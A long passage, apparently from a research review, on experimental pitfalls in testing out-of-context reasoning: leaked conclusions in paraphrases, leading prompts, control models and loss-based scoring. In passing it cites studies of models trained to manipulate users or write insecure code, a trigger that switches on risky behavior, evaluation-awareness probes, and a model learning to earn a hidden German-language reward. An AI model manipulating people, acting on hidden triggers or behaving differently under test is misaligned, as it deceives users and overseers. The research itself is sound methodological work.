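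The researchers then had a language model expand the training data. In one prompt, they gave it a single sentence and asked for rewordings and inferences. The prompt included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" became several sentences, including "zax are shorter than trillips." In another, they supplied all the training documents together and asked the model to list every logical consequence of one of them and to be "as complete as possible." Fine-tuning on the expanded data improved results on all four datasets, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the one with the original documents in its prompt. Categories with only one known fact remained difficult.

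This method clearly succeeds at adding knowledge to a model, but its success is weak evidence of out-of-context reasoning. The model that wrote the new text had the premises in its prompt and could work out the conclusions in writing. If the expanded data includes "zax are shorter than trillips", the fine-tuned model can answer the reversed question by recalling that sentence. The gain shows that a model can derive the conclusions from premises in its prompt, and that fine-tuning can store them.

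The fine-tuned model may also have learned to draw some conclusions itself. The expanded data improved its answers to reworded questions about the original facts as well as its new inferences. To measure any such ability to draw conclusions, an experimenter would have to remove every tested conclusion from the expanded data, keep the conclusions about other entities, and train again. A remaining gain would suggest that the model had learned something more general from the examples.

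### Keeping the benefit without the leak

The simplest precaution is to read the paraphrases, as Berglund and colleagues did. Checking a small sample is not enough, because it can easily miss a few paraphrases that state the conclusion. If three of 300 do, a reader who checks 30 at random has a 73% chance of seeing none of them, but the model will train on all three.

When there are thousands of documents to audit, a language model can help. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave a model one document to confirm that it could answer a question. An experimenter can use the same check to filter out training documents. The experimenter gives a model one document at a time, asks the two-hop question without listing possible answers, and removes the document if the model answers correctly.

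A program can also discard every document that contains both ends of the inference, here "Russ" and "Showing." This removes the honeymoon sentence as well as the stated conclusion. It misses indirect references, such as "Hay's husband" for Russ, so it is best to search for those too. For the chatbots, the two ends are a name and a behavior, and a search for the word "German" will not find a sample reply written in German. Berglund and colleagues graded the German task with a language-detection program, and an experimenter could run such a program on the training text.

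This filter does not work for reversal. Any sentence that teaches the model about Russ's marriage to Hay has to mention both of them, so the filter would delete the premise. The experimenter has to check the order of the names instead and reject sentences that begin with Hay.

Separate documents may also end up side by side during training, because researchers often join short texts into longer sequences to use computers efficiently, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. Joining the sentences about Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace can create the same shortcut as putting them in one document, even though each passed the filter. Premises for the same question should therefore go into different sequences. Another reason to keep texts apart is that Lampinen and colleagues' expanded data worked better when they split it into single sentences, possibly because a model learns little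 from predicting a fact it has just read in other words.

A fair comparison between copies and paraphrases also needs equal amounts of text, because paraphrases tend to be longer than the original. If the original sentence has 8 tokens and the average paraphrase has 20, then 300 copies come to 2,400 tokens and 300 paraphrases to 6,000. An experimenter can repeat the original more often to match the token count, but then the model sees the fact more often as copies than as paraphrases. Running two comparisons is safest, one with equal tokens and one with equal mentions. Even then the training may differ in strength, since O'Neill and colleagues found that 24 steps on a repeated sentence changed the model's parameters more than 24 steps on varied examples.

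The number of paraphrases is a poor measure of how varied they are. *SPA* (2026) reports several measures of diversity for generated training text, including the compression ratio, which is high when a program can shrink a text a lot because it is repetitive, and Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the texts share. These measures would help explain why 300 paraphrases are enough in one study and not in another, but they can't detect a leaked conclusion, which may even make the text look more diverse.

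Researchers can learn more by training a separate model at each level of the scale, from copies through rewordings and reorderings to stated consequences, and reporting all the scores. If accuracy on two-hop questions rises with rewording alone, leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. If it stays at chance until the text includes consequences, the model is probably recalling them. Allen-Zhu and Li's results show why each step needs its own score. Rewording and reordering each helped a good deal, but neither helped nearly as much as the two together.

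The tested facts may not need many paraphrases. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the people varied biographies, accuracy also rose for people with a single biography. Jang and colleagues similarly improved the retrieval of new facts by varying the form of old ones. An experimenter could therefore paraphrase a large set of unrelated facts freely and state the tested premises in a few sentences, each checked by hand. Neither study tested two-hop questions, so it is unclear whether this would make the premises available enough for a model to combine.

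## Test prompts that give the answer away or hide what the model knows

Even if the training text contains every premise and no conclusion, the test prompt can supply part of the reasoning. It can also be so unfamiliar that a model with the right knowledge fails.

### How a prompt can help too much

A distinctive word in a prompt can help the model recall the training document that contains it. Berglund and colleagues describe three ways to get the same German reply from a model. In the first, the prompt includes the instruction to answer in German. In the second, the prompt exactly matches a training example, so the model only has to repeat what came next. In the third, the prompt shares no keyword with the document that describes Pangolin, an AI assistant that answers in German, so the model has to work out how the two are related. Their hardest test therefore refers to Pangolin as "the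 AI assistant with a 64k context window," because the training documents that mention this context window never mention German.

An experimenter can't remove every word that a question shares with the premises. A question about Russ's spouse has to name Russ, who also appears in the first premise. But it should share no distinctive word with the second premise, "Hay was born in Showing", because that sentence contains the answer.

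Shared words probably matter by degrees. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines a different side effect of fine-tuning, in which harmless training data leads to bad behavior. When the researchers reworded the test questions and removed the most influential words, the models misbehaved less often but still did so sometimes. An experimenter can test a question with and without the shared words to see how much of a score depends on the overlap.

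A test prompt that copies a whole training template is riskier than one that shares a word with the training text. One of the training sentences that Balesni and colleagues used is "The city which saw the birth of Hay is Showing." If a prompt begins with "The city which saw the birth of", the model may complete the familiar sentence with a city from the dataset. Balesni and colleagues tested knowledge of the single facts with the same questions they had used in training, so high scores don't prove that the model could retrieve the facts from a new wording.

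Naming the bridge entity turns a two-hop question into a one-hop question, as in "Where was Russ's spouse, Hay, born?" Naming the task is the equivalent mistake in the chatbot tests. The question "Which calling code would Aardvark give for Australia?" reveals what Aardvark does, which the model was supposed to recall.

A short list of options also helps the model, including in multiple-choice tests of reversal, because it can pick the option it has seen in training. Balesni and colleagues limited their open-weight models, whose parameters are public, to the valid answers in the test set. This stops a model from refusing or writing out steps, but makes guessing easier.

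Worked examples are harder to judge. Balesni and colleagues put 20 in each prompt, drawn from the training data. These show the model that it has to combine two facts and reply with a city, but they don't reveal whom Russ married. That is acceptable when testing whether the model can combine facts when the prompt makes the task clear. A chatbot test measures whether the model can infer the task itself, so an example of the chatbot's behavior would invalidate the test.

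To find prompts that give too much away, an experimenter can delete part of the question and ask again. Balesni and colleagues did this in a separate test on real facts, with questions such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" They asked each question without the starting name or without the first relation, here the record label, and discarded any that a model still answered correctly. For the invented couple, the shortened question would be "In which city was the spouse born?" If a model still replies "Showing", it doesn't need to know anything about Russ to answer.

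### Replies that state the task first

Berglund and colleagues read ten replies per task to check whether the model was reciting a chatbot's description before answering, and found none that did. But their automatic grading would have accepted such replies. For calling codes, the program only checked whether the right number appeared somewhere in the reply.

In a short follow-up to the study using davinci-002, a similar OpenAI model, another researcher found that many of the supposedly immediate answers stated the task first. For example, a model answering as Aardvark might write "The calling code for Australia is +61" instead of just "+61." The training text repeatedly links Aardvark to calling codes, so the model can produce the phrase "calling code" by association. It then needs only Australia's code, which it already knew from pretraining. The reply therefore contains the intermediate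 step, even though it doesn't look like a chain of thought.

The researcher then counted only replies that gave the answer directly, and accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought the strict score back to about 34%. The model could probably have answered directly all along but needed examples of the expected format. The researcher still recommends strict scoring, because a harder task might require the model to write out a step before answering.

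The two checks may differ because the researchers counted different things as reasoning. Someone looking for a recited description such as "Aardvark gives calling codes" could easily overlook "The calling code for Australia is." A scoring rule therefore has to specify what a reply may contain before the answer, preferably nothing.

The follow-up also tested more varied training text. The researcher had GPT-4 rewrite the chatbot descriptions as reports, poems and other unusual forms. In one, Narwhal, which labels a text's sentiment, became "the Sentiment Detective." The effects were very uneven:

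| Task | Change in accuracy with "creative" paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Giving calling codes | +70% |
| Answering in German | From 0% to 20% |
| Extracting names and labeling sentiment | About +8% each |
| Other tasks | No benefit |

Many of the paraphrases were ridiculous, and the researcher could not tell which ones helped. Adding more paraphrases had no further benefit and lowered accuracy on the tasks demonstrated in the training data, presumably because the demonstrations became a smaller share of the data.

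The researcher also invented several new chatbots to test whether the model could perform less standard tasks from a description. The model improved on two of the tasks, naming the month of a holiday and replying with a much larger number, which were probably the easiest. Automatic scores also suggested that it succeeded at a task involving predictions of cryptocurrency prices, but the researcher read the replies and judged that result spurious.

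These experiments used very old models. In the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans recommends the 2023 papers for their experimental designs and concepts but notes that they focus on weaker models. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current models, but a lenient grading program can make the same mistake with any model.

### The same knowledge in different formats

In the follow-up, accuracy ranged from 32% to 50% depending on the prompt format. An experimenter who used only one format could have reported either number. That 18-point range is larger than many improvements researchers try to measure.

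Berglund and colleagues had also found large differences. The scores below are averages over the seven chatbots for their largest GPT-3 model, and the training data was the same for every score.

| Test format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The format of the training demonstrations, which includes written reasoning | 42% |
| "Pangolin is given the input...", followed by the chatbot's name | 37% |
| A question about how Pangolin would respond | 34% |
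| The input and the reply as two labeled lines | 29% |
| A line of Python code that calls Pangolin as a function | 19% |
| The question about Pangolin, after a worked example | 8% |
| The Python code, after a worked example | 5% |

The highest score came from a familiar template that also encouraged written reasoning, so it does not cleanly measure reasoning without chain of thought (CoT). The format that scored 37%, which Berglund and colleagues used for most of their experiments, is a better basis for claims about latent reasoning. When the question looked like Python code, the model used the descriptions it had learned only about half as often. Testing only that format would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

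The worked examples in the last two rows showed the model acting on the description of a different chatbot. The researchers hoped this would prompt it to do the same for Pangolin, but accuracy dropped sharply. The reason is unclear, but the model may have copied the behavior in the single example instead of the general idea of following a description. In the follow-up, worked examples restored the strict score. An experimenter therefore can't assume that examples only clarify the format.

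A familiar format does not always help. In the follow-up, accuracy fell from 40% to 32% when the researcher added the extra prompt formats to the training data. The researcher found this surprising and did not explain it. Even when adding test formats to the training data works, the experimenter can no longer tell whether the model would recognize the question in a new form.

Format can also mislead researchers who study a model's internal state. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads this state, trained to distinguish test questions from ordinary use. When researchers rewrote ordinary requests in a test format such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. After they retrained it on data in which format was not correlated with purpose, this error fell to 7.2%. The equivalent precaution in a test of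 out-of-context reasoning is to put every question in every format. If all the one-hop questions are in a familiar format and all the two-hop questions are in a new one, the experimenter can't tell whether the model struggles with the reasoning or the format.

### When the model may not be answering at all

Before fine-tuning, the models in the chatbot study were base models, which have gone through pretraining but not the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test such models, that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at a right one. The model produces a likely continuation of the text, and a correct answer is only one possible continuation.

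Textbooks sometimes show a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that receives a multiple-choice question might continue with "C. The answer is incorrect because..." A grading program that reads only the letter would record a reasoning error. The model might also turn its answer into a new exercise by asking whether C is true or false. Instructions in the prompt don't rule out either continuation, since textbooks can contain instructions too.

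Right answers can be equally misleading. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," for which "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion. They then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", from which "Ann had lunch" does not follow. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds by repeating whichever half of the first sentence had not yet been repeated. A researcher who tested only the valid form could have mistaken this habit for logical reasoning. A good test therefore includes questions for which the suspected shortcut gives a wrong answer.

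Chan and colleagues recommend testing models trained to follow instructions, because these models' mistakes are better evidence of a real limitation. They accept that worked examples could also show a base model what to do, but warn that the model may copy the examples' format or how often each answer appears in them.

Their objection is weaker when fine-tuning has already taught a model to answer questions. Balesni and colleagues used instruction-trained models, which answered the one-hop questions almost perfectly, so these models are unlikely to have failed the two-hop questions because they weren't answering. But instruction training can make direct answers harder to get. In the follow-up to the chatbot study, GPT-3.5, a chat model, scored only about 13% under the strict rule, and the researcher went back to davinci-002 partly because it more readily gave immediate replies.

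### Repairing a prompt

Suppose the training text contains the usual facts about Russ, Hay and Showing in separate documents. This prompt gives most of the inference away:

> Virgin is married to Ha, who was born in Active, so Virgin's spouse was born in Active. Russ is married to Hay. The city which saw the birth of Russ's spouse is: Showing, Paris, Tokyo or Rome?

A better version is:

> Reply with the name of one city and no other words. For example, the reply to "What is the capital of Peru?" is "Lima." What is the birthplace of the person Russ married?

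| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Remove "Russ is married to Hay" | It names the bridge entity, so the model needs only one fact from training. |
| Replace "The city which saw the birth of" | It copies a training sentence. The experimenter has to keep the new wording out of the training text. |
| Remove the four cities | Only Showing appears in the training text, so the model could choose it because it is familiar. |
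| Replace the example about Virgin | It shows how to combine the facts and encourages the model to write out the steps. The new example shows only the format. |
| Ask for one city and no other words | It discourages the model from writing "Hay" first and makes such replies easy to detect. |

The model might fail the repaired prompt because the wording is too unfamiliar. To check, the experimenter should also ask one-hop questions in new wording, such as "What is the birthplace of Hay?" and "What is the name of the person Russ married?", with similar instructions. Reusing the one-hop questions from training would not reveal a problem with the new wording.

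Balesni and colleagues score a reply as correct only if it does not also contain the bridge entity. This catches "Hay was born in Showing", but it can miss a chatbot's intermediate step when that step is a description instead of a name, as with the calling codes. It is safer to accept only the bare answer and to count correct replies with extra text separately. Many such replies probably mean that the prompt needs a clearer format, and it would be wrong to treat them all as failures of reasoning.

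The experimenter should then repeat the test in several formats, chosen before seeing any results. Berglund and colleagues report that they tried out different prompts for asking how Pangolin would respond and kept the one that scored best on a set of test questions. This inflates the final score if those questions also count toward it. Using separate questions to choose the prompt avoids the problem.

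Results for each format are more informative than an average alone. An average of 40% across five formats could mean that the model scores 40% in each, or that it scores 100% in two and zero in the other three. Asking the same questions in more formats also doesn't test more facts. Balesni and colleagues' 243 test questions would yield 1,215 replies in five formats, but the replies about Russ all depend on the same two premises, so the experimenter can't treat them as five independent successes or failures.

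## Baselines and control models

Experimenters compare a model's score with other scores obtained in nearly the same way, to tell reasoning apart from prior knowledge, habits picked up in fine-tuning, and lucky guesses.

| Comparison | What it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | Prior knowledge | The model may refuse to answer, which makes its score too low. |
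| A model fine-tuned on unrelated facts | Effects of fine-tuning itself, such as shorter answers | The unrelated facts may also differ in format or amount. |
| A model trained without one premise | Dependence on that premise | Deleting a premise can also remove a name or an answer from the training text. |
| Shuffled pairings | Learned answer frequencies | Shuffling also separates a name from the answer it suggests. |
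| Both premises in the prompt | A rough ceiling for the score | Some models do better after fine-tuning than with the same text in the prompt. |
| One-hop questions | Whether the model learned each fact | The model may know Hay's birthplace only when the question names Hay. |
| The two-hop question with written steps | Whether the model can use the facts at all | A right answer is no evidence of latent reasoning. |

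The control model trained on unrelated facts is easy to overlook. Suppose a model usually declines to name a city before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on any set of short answers makes it more willing to guess. Its score will rise even if it learns nothing about Russ. A control model fine-tuned on the same number of questions about invented restaurants should then improve just as much.

Experimenters can shuffle pairings by testing one model against the wrong answers or by training a second model on facts paired differently. For example, Russ's spouse might be born in the city of Showing in the first model's data. In the second model's data, Russ might be married to Virgin, who was born in Active. If the models combine their facts, the first should answer "Showing" when asked where Russ's spouse was born, and the second should answer "Active". A clue in Russ's name would instead push both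 models toward the same city.

If a model answers the one-hop questions but can answer the two-hop question only when it writes out the steps, the problem is probably in latent reasoning. Putting the premises in the prompt shows how much difficulty remains when the model doesn't have to recall them. Berglund and colleagues did this with their chatbot descriptions, since a model can fail to act as Aardvark, one of the chatbots, simply because it hasn't learned Zimbabwe's calling code. The smaller models did worse even with the description in the prompt, so poor recall only partly explained those models' low scores.

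### Removing each premise in turn

A fuller test of a two-hop inference requires four models. Premise A is the marriages, such as Russ's to Hay, and premise B is the spouses' birthplaces. One model trains on both premises, one on A only, one on B only and one on neither. The experimenter replaces each missing premise with the same number of documents about something else. In this hypothetical example, the prompt lists 20 cities, and each is the correct answer equally often. The accuracies in this table are invented.

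| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 5% | 5% |
| **A present** | 5% | 40% |

Neither premise helps alone, since the marriage facts don't include birthplaces and the birthplace facts aren't linked to Russ. Only the model with both premises beats chance, as one would expect if it combines them.

Suppose 40% of the spouses were born in Showing. A model trained only on birthplaces can learn to answer "Showing" every time and score 40%. Adding the marriages to its training data may not change its score. An experimenter who compared only the model trained on both premises and the model trained on neither would see a gain of 35 points and might credit it to reasoning.

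One way to correct for this is to subtract what each premise contributes alone:

interaction = score(A and B) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(neither)

The result is 35 points in the table and zero when most of the score comes from the popularity of Showing. But a positive interaction doesn't show that the model combined the premises if the other scores have risen too. Suppose the marriage documents mention wedding venues, which rule out half of the 20 cities, and only five cities ever appear as birthplaces. The venues alone raise accuracy from 5% to 10%, and the birthplaces alone raise it to 20%. Together they leave an average of 2.5 cities, so a guess is right 40% of the time. The interaction is 40 − 10 − 20 + 5 = 15 points, although the model never worked out where Russ's spouse was born. Because separate clues can multiply each other's effect, the interaction is clear evidence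 only when accuracy rises in the model with both premises and in no other.

Even this pattern doesn't rule out the shortcut that arises when software puts a marriage and a birthplace in the same training sequence, because that shortcut also requires both premises. The design also takes a lot of compute, since five seeds for each of the four models require 20 fine-tuning runs.

### A hidden reward for answering in German

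In the third experiment of *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on descriptions of ten chatbots and sample conversations with two of them. They also fine-tuned a control model on the same data with one premise removed, leaving out the 300 descriptions of Pangolin, the chatbot that answers in German. The two datasets differed by less than 10%.

The researchers then trained both models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each prompt asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The score was

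reward = sentiment + 10 × German

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for positive reviews, and German is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise.

The control model learned to write more positive reviews and leveled off at a reward of about 0.95, but it never learned to earn the bonus for German. The model fine-tuned on text about Pangolin reached 9.16, with 88% of its replies in German. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned each version with five seeds and ran reinforcement learning ten times on each resulting model, for 50 runs per version. The standard error of the 9.16 reward was 0.17, so luck in training can't plausibly explain the gap.

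This is strong evidence that the descriptions caused the model to find the bonus. It doesn't measure how often the model acted on them before reinforcement learning, which amplifies rare successes. In an earlier test, LLaMA-7B answered as Pangolin in German only 9% of the time, but a few German replies with ten times the usual reward could be enough to start that amplification. The control's training data also left out text about German in general, as well as the text about Pangolin. A stricter control would keep that text but attribute the German replies to another chatbot.

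### Hidden functions and places

The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* needed other baselines because the model infers each hidden value from thousands of examples, so there is no single premise to remove. In the Functions task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short Python programs and their outputs. The programs applied 19 functions, such as x + 14 and x mod 2, to whole numbers. Each function had a random six-letter name, and no program contained its definition. The researchers then asked the model what each function computes.

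A model might answer "x + 14" fairly often regardless of the question. To measure this, the researchers checked how often it gave that definition when they asked about other functions. If the model always gives one of the 19 definitions, its probabilities for them add up to 1, so this baseline averages 1/19, or about 5%. The actual baseline was 3%, presumably because some replies were not valid definitions. *Connecting the Dots* reports these average probabilities of a correct answer:

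| Task | Fine-tuned models | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition | 43% | 3% |
| Choose its description from five options | 74% | 20% |
| Find an input that gives a stated output | 60% | 11% |
| Apply one function to the result of another | 23% | 8% |

The last task is the weakest evidence because the researchers had trained the models on similar combinations of other functions, and the gain over the baseline was only 6 points, according to the paper's text.

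The Locations task used code numbers for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training data contained only distances and directions between each coded city and known cities at least 2,000 km away. Ten GPT-3.5 models, each with its own code numbers, named the correct city 56% of the time on average.

The researchers used the untrained model as a baseline for multiple-choice questions and found a flaw in the options. When the options were France and its nearest neighbors, even the untrained model tended to pick France, because it favored the country in the middle. They therefore offered a set of countries around Belgium instead. With similarly chosen options, the fine-tuned models gave the right answer a 57% probability when asked about typical food.

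Results varied widely between functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. They also struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. Some function names beginning with "py" led the model to print a Python object instead of a definition. But in a separate run, the models did well on x + 883, so they can do well on a function without having seen it often in pretraining.

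*Connecting the Dots* also shows how a matched control can reveal learning that accuracy does not show. The researchers trained some models on a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time and others on a coin that does so 80% of the time. When asked which figure was right, every model preferred 80%, so the preferred answer did not distinguish the two groups. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the strength of the preference correctly identified the training data of 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. However, GPT-3.5 completely failed to tell biased coins from fair ones.

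### When a general shift looks like an inference

A fine-tuned model can outperform the same model before fine-tuning by favoring a certain kind of answer on every question. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that this may explain much of the apparent reasoning in fine-tuning experiments. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices.

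A model represents each token as long lists of numbers, called vectors. LoRA can add a different vector for every token, but Wang and colleagues found that it often added nearly the same one. In one task, they trained Gemma to choose consistently between risky and safe options, without labelling the options as risky or safe, and then asked it about its attitude to risk. They compared the vectors that LoRA added to 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways and 0 if their directions are unrelated. It was close to 1 or −1 for almost every pair.

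The researchers then removed LoRA and trained a single vector, called a steering vector, to add to the original model. It worked as well as LoRA or better on the risk task and on versions of the Functions and Locations tasks. A model steered toward risk will probably say "risk" when asked to describe itself, but it may say so because risk has become a more likely answer to many questions. In that case, the model would not need to infer anything from its past choices to describe itself correctly.

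Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the result to models trained to write insecure code and to models trained to manipulate a user into saying a particular word. The coding model correctly described its behavior in 85% of answers with LoRA in a single layer, and in 87% with a trained steering vector. The vectors were specific to their subject, so the shift is not a general tendency to admit to bad behavior. Vectors from the risk task produced matching descriptions in only 18% to 22% of answers about code, and those from the coding task in 10% to 11% of answers about risk. The paper's results tables don't include the models before fine-tuning, so it is hard to say whether even these low rates are above chance.

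"Constant" is a slight exaggeration. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so LoRA could add the same direction strongly for one prompt and weakly for another. In the Functions and Locations tasks, Wang and colleagues added their trained steering vectors only to the tokens of the code name. This amounts to teaching the model that "City 12345" means Tokyo, which is close to what the experiment was meant to show, though the model still has to use its knowledge of Tokyo to answer questions about Japanese food. Their other task, in which a trigger in the prompt turns on risky behavior, is inconclusive because neither LoRA nor steering vectors led the model to report the trigger reliably.

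A single vector added everywhere also can't make one model identify one code as Paris and another as Tokyo. The models in *Connecting the Dots* learned five cities at once, and the baseline for open-ended questions used the other cities' codes, so a general shift toward Paris would have raised both the score and the baseline. The challenge is much more serious for experiments where every test question has the same kind of answer, such as those on a model's attitude to risk.

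Those experiments need prompts on which the behavior should not appear. For a model trained to take risks, an experimenter can ask whether a cautious friend prefers risk or safety. For Pangolin, the experimenter can ask the same questions in prompts that name Quokka, prompts that name a chatbot absent from the training data, and prompts that name no chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on the Pangolin descriptions raises the share of German replies from 2% to 40% when the prompt names Pangolin and from 2% to 35% when it names Quokka. Then only 5 points of the 38-point increase are specific to Pangolin.

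Berglund and colleagues ran a check of this kind after reinforcement learning by prompting the model as Barracuda, which answers in French, and as Narwhal, which answers in Spanish in this experiment. Both answered in German more often than before, but the increase was about a tenth as large for Barracuda as for Pangolin, and smaller still for Narwhal. The model had therefore learned mainly to speak German as Pangolin. The same check before reinforcement learning would have been more informative about the descriptions themselves.

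A model can also appear to reason when it is only matching words in the prompt to words in its training data. *Tell, don't show* (2023) studied models trained on statements that conflict with the patterns in other training examples. The statements still influenced the models' predictions, and several variants of the experiment ruled out simple word matching as the explanation.

### Two recent studies and their controls

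In the abduction study, GPT-4o could infer a chatbot's name from sample replies only for Pangolin, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not do so for any chatbot. Imran and colleagues compared the trained GPT-4o with control models and with its own answers when it saw no sample replies. The control models never identified themselves as any of the chatbots, as expected, because they had not been trained on the chatbot descriptions. The trained GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without any examples and at least 84% of the time after seeing German replies. The German replies therefore raised the rate by about 35 points, and a comparison with the control models alone would have made the effect look more than twice as large.

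Imran and colleagues also tested whether reading about Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels, makes that behavior easier to learn. They trained models in seven rounds on replies with more and more such words. GPT-4o models that had read the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while the control took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

This control is weaker than the one in the German experiment because it skipped the first stage of fine-tuning. The researchers note that this stage also taught the models to give shorter replies of similar length, and they don't know how that affected the results. A model trained on descriptions of Pangolin and Albatross, but not Axolotl, would have separated the effect of the Axolotl descriptions from the effect of reply length. The model's statements about itself are also ambiguous evidence. It called itself Axolotl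 more often at first, but the rate declined after the second round and was below its starting level by the sixth, even as the model's replies became more like Axolotl's.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* used a better comparison and found a null result. Its author, Owen Terry, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favorite teams from coastal US states and another to name favorite teams from the South. Each dataset had just under 100 examples. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative. To test this, he asked both models to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

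The prediction failed. Both models' answers shifted from the original model's, but mostly in the same way and with no consistent political leaning. For instance, both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original model almost always answered 9. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, it could have looked as if the model had inferred conservative views from Southern teams. But the coastal model sometimes gave the same answer, so the region was probably not the cause.

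The actual cause of the change is unclear. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or may have become less coherent. When asked to explain the rating of 1, the Southern model once replied, "My response should have been a 9." Training a third model to name a favorite color would have helped test whether learning to state preferences was enough to cause the change. The null result is also limited because Terry trained only one model on each dataset, and because some Southern states are coastal, so the two sets of teams may have overlapped.

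## Accuracy, probability and partial knowledge

Partial learning may not show up in accuracy, because a right answer can become much more probable and still rank below a wrong one. Researchers therefore also compare the probabilities the model assigns to different answers.

### Accuracy and loss

Suppose a test has N questions, and aᵢ is the correct answer to question qᵢ. The simplest score is exact-match accuracy:

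exact-match accuracy = (number of replies identical to the correct answer) / N

Accuracy among fixed options ignores every answer outside a list. The experimenter looks up the probability of each option and checks whether the correct one is highest:

fixed-option accuracy = share of questions where P(aᵢ | qᵢ) > P(c | qᵢ) for every other option c

With k equally common options, the chance level is 1/k. The prompt does not have to list the options, because the experimenter can afterwards compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

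The loss on the correct answers uses the probabilities themselves:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(aᵢ | qᵢ)

For the shuffled-answer baseline, the experimenter computes the same quantity after giving each question the answer bᵢ to a different question:

shuffled loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(bᵢ | qᵢ)

Balesni and colleagues call the gap between the two the loss advantage:

loss advantage = shuffled loss − loss

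It is positive if the model favors the correct answers over answers that belong to other questions.

Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer, "Showing", as the birth city of Russ's spouse from 0.001 to 0.05. The probability of "Paris", which is not in the training data, stays at 0.30. The model answers "Paris" before and after fine-tuning, so exact-match accuracy remains zero. But the loss, calculated with the natural logarithm, falls from 6.91 to 3.00 nats.

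This drop could mean that the model has connected Russ to Showing, or that it has learned only that the answer is one of the ten cities in the dataset. The probabilities of the other nine cities show which explanation is right.

| | Before training | Model connects Russ to Showing | Model knows only the ten cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Paris | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of Showing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
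| Probability of each other city in the dataset | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Choice among the ten cities | Chance | Right | Chance |
| Loss on "Showing" | 6.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Loss on the other cities | 6.91 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Loss advantage | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |

In the third column, 2.3 of the 3.9 nats come from learning which cities are possible answers, and the other 1.6 come from connecting Russ to one of them. In the last column, the whole drop comes from learning the possible answers. If a model's probabilities are the same for every question, shuffling the answers only reorders the terms of the sum, so the loss advantage is exactly zero.

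The shuffle should never pair a question with its correct answer. If ten cities are equally common as answers, a random shuffle would do this about a tenth of the time, which would shrink the loss advantage by a tenth.

### Training can raise an answer's probability everywhere

The last column of the table describes a common side effect of training. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. One text made the odd claim that people associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, a model also suggested vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

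The researchers call this priming and measure it by dividing the word's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. Priming was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs. It occurred mainly when the word's probability in the training text was below about 0.001 before training. Researchers who invent facts choose ones that are hard to guess, so the answers usually start below that level. An experiment that compares only the probability of "Showing" before and after training is therefore likely to find an increase even if the model can't combine any facts. Priming should also raise the probability of "Showing" for questions about other people, so researchers can detect it with the shuffled answers.

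### Probability tests of reversal

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the chatbot study, uses a similar baseline to examine the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to answer questions that require "B is A". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." When given the description and asked for the name, the models had close to zero accuracy. The researchers then checked whether the models at least assigned the correct name a higher probability than a random wrong one.

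They did this for 30 invented people, averaging each name's log-probability over ten new prompts. Four model sizes with three seeds each gave 12 runs. The difference was not significant in any run under either a paired t-test, which compares averages, or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. In 11 of the 12 runs, the random name was more probable on average.

This is stronger evidence of failure than zero accuracy. In most runs, the correct name had an average log-probability of about −10.5, or a probability of roughly 1 in 36,000. If training had made the name a hundred times more likely, the model would still have produced it only about 0.3% of the time, and accuracy would probably have stayed at zero. The probability test would easily have detected a change that large.

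The test could have missed a small increase in probability. The reported p-values imply a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 nats in most runs, so a single run could fail to detect a doubling of the probability (0.69 nats). The 12 runs together make a general increase unlikely, although they are not independent because they all used the same 30 people.

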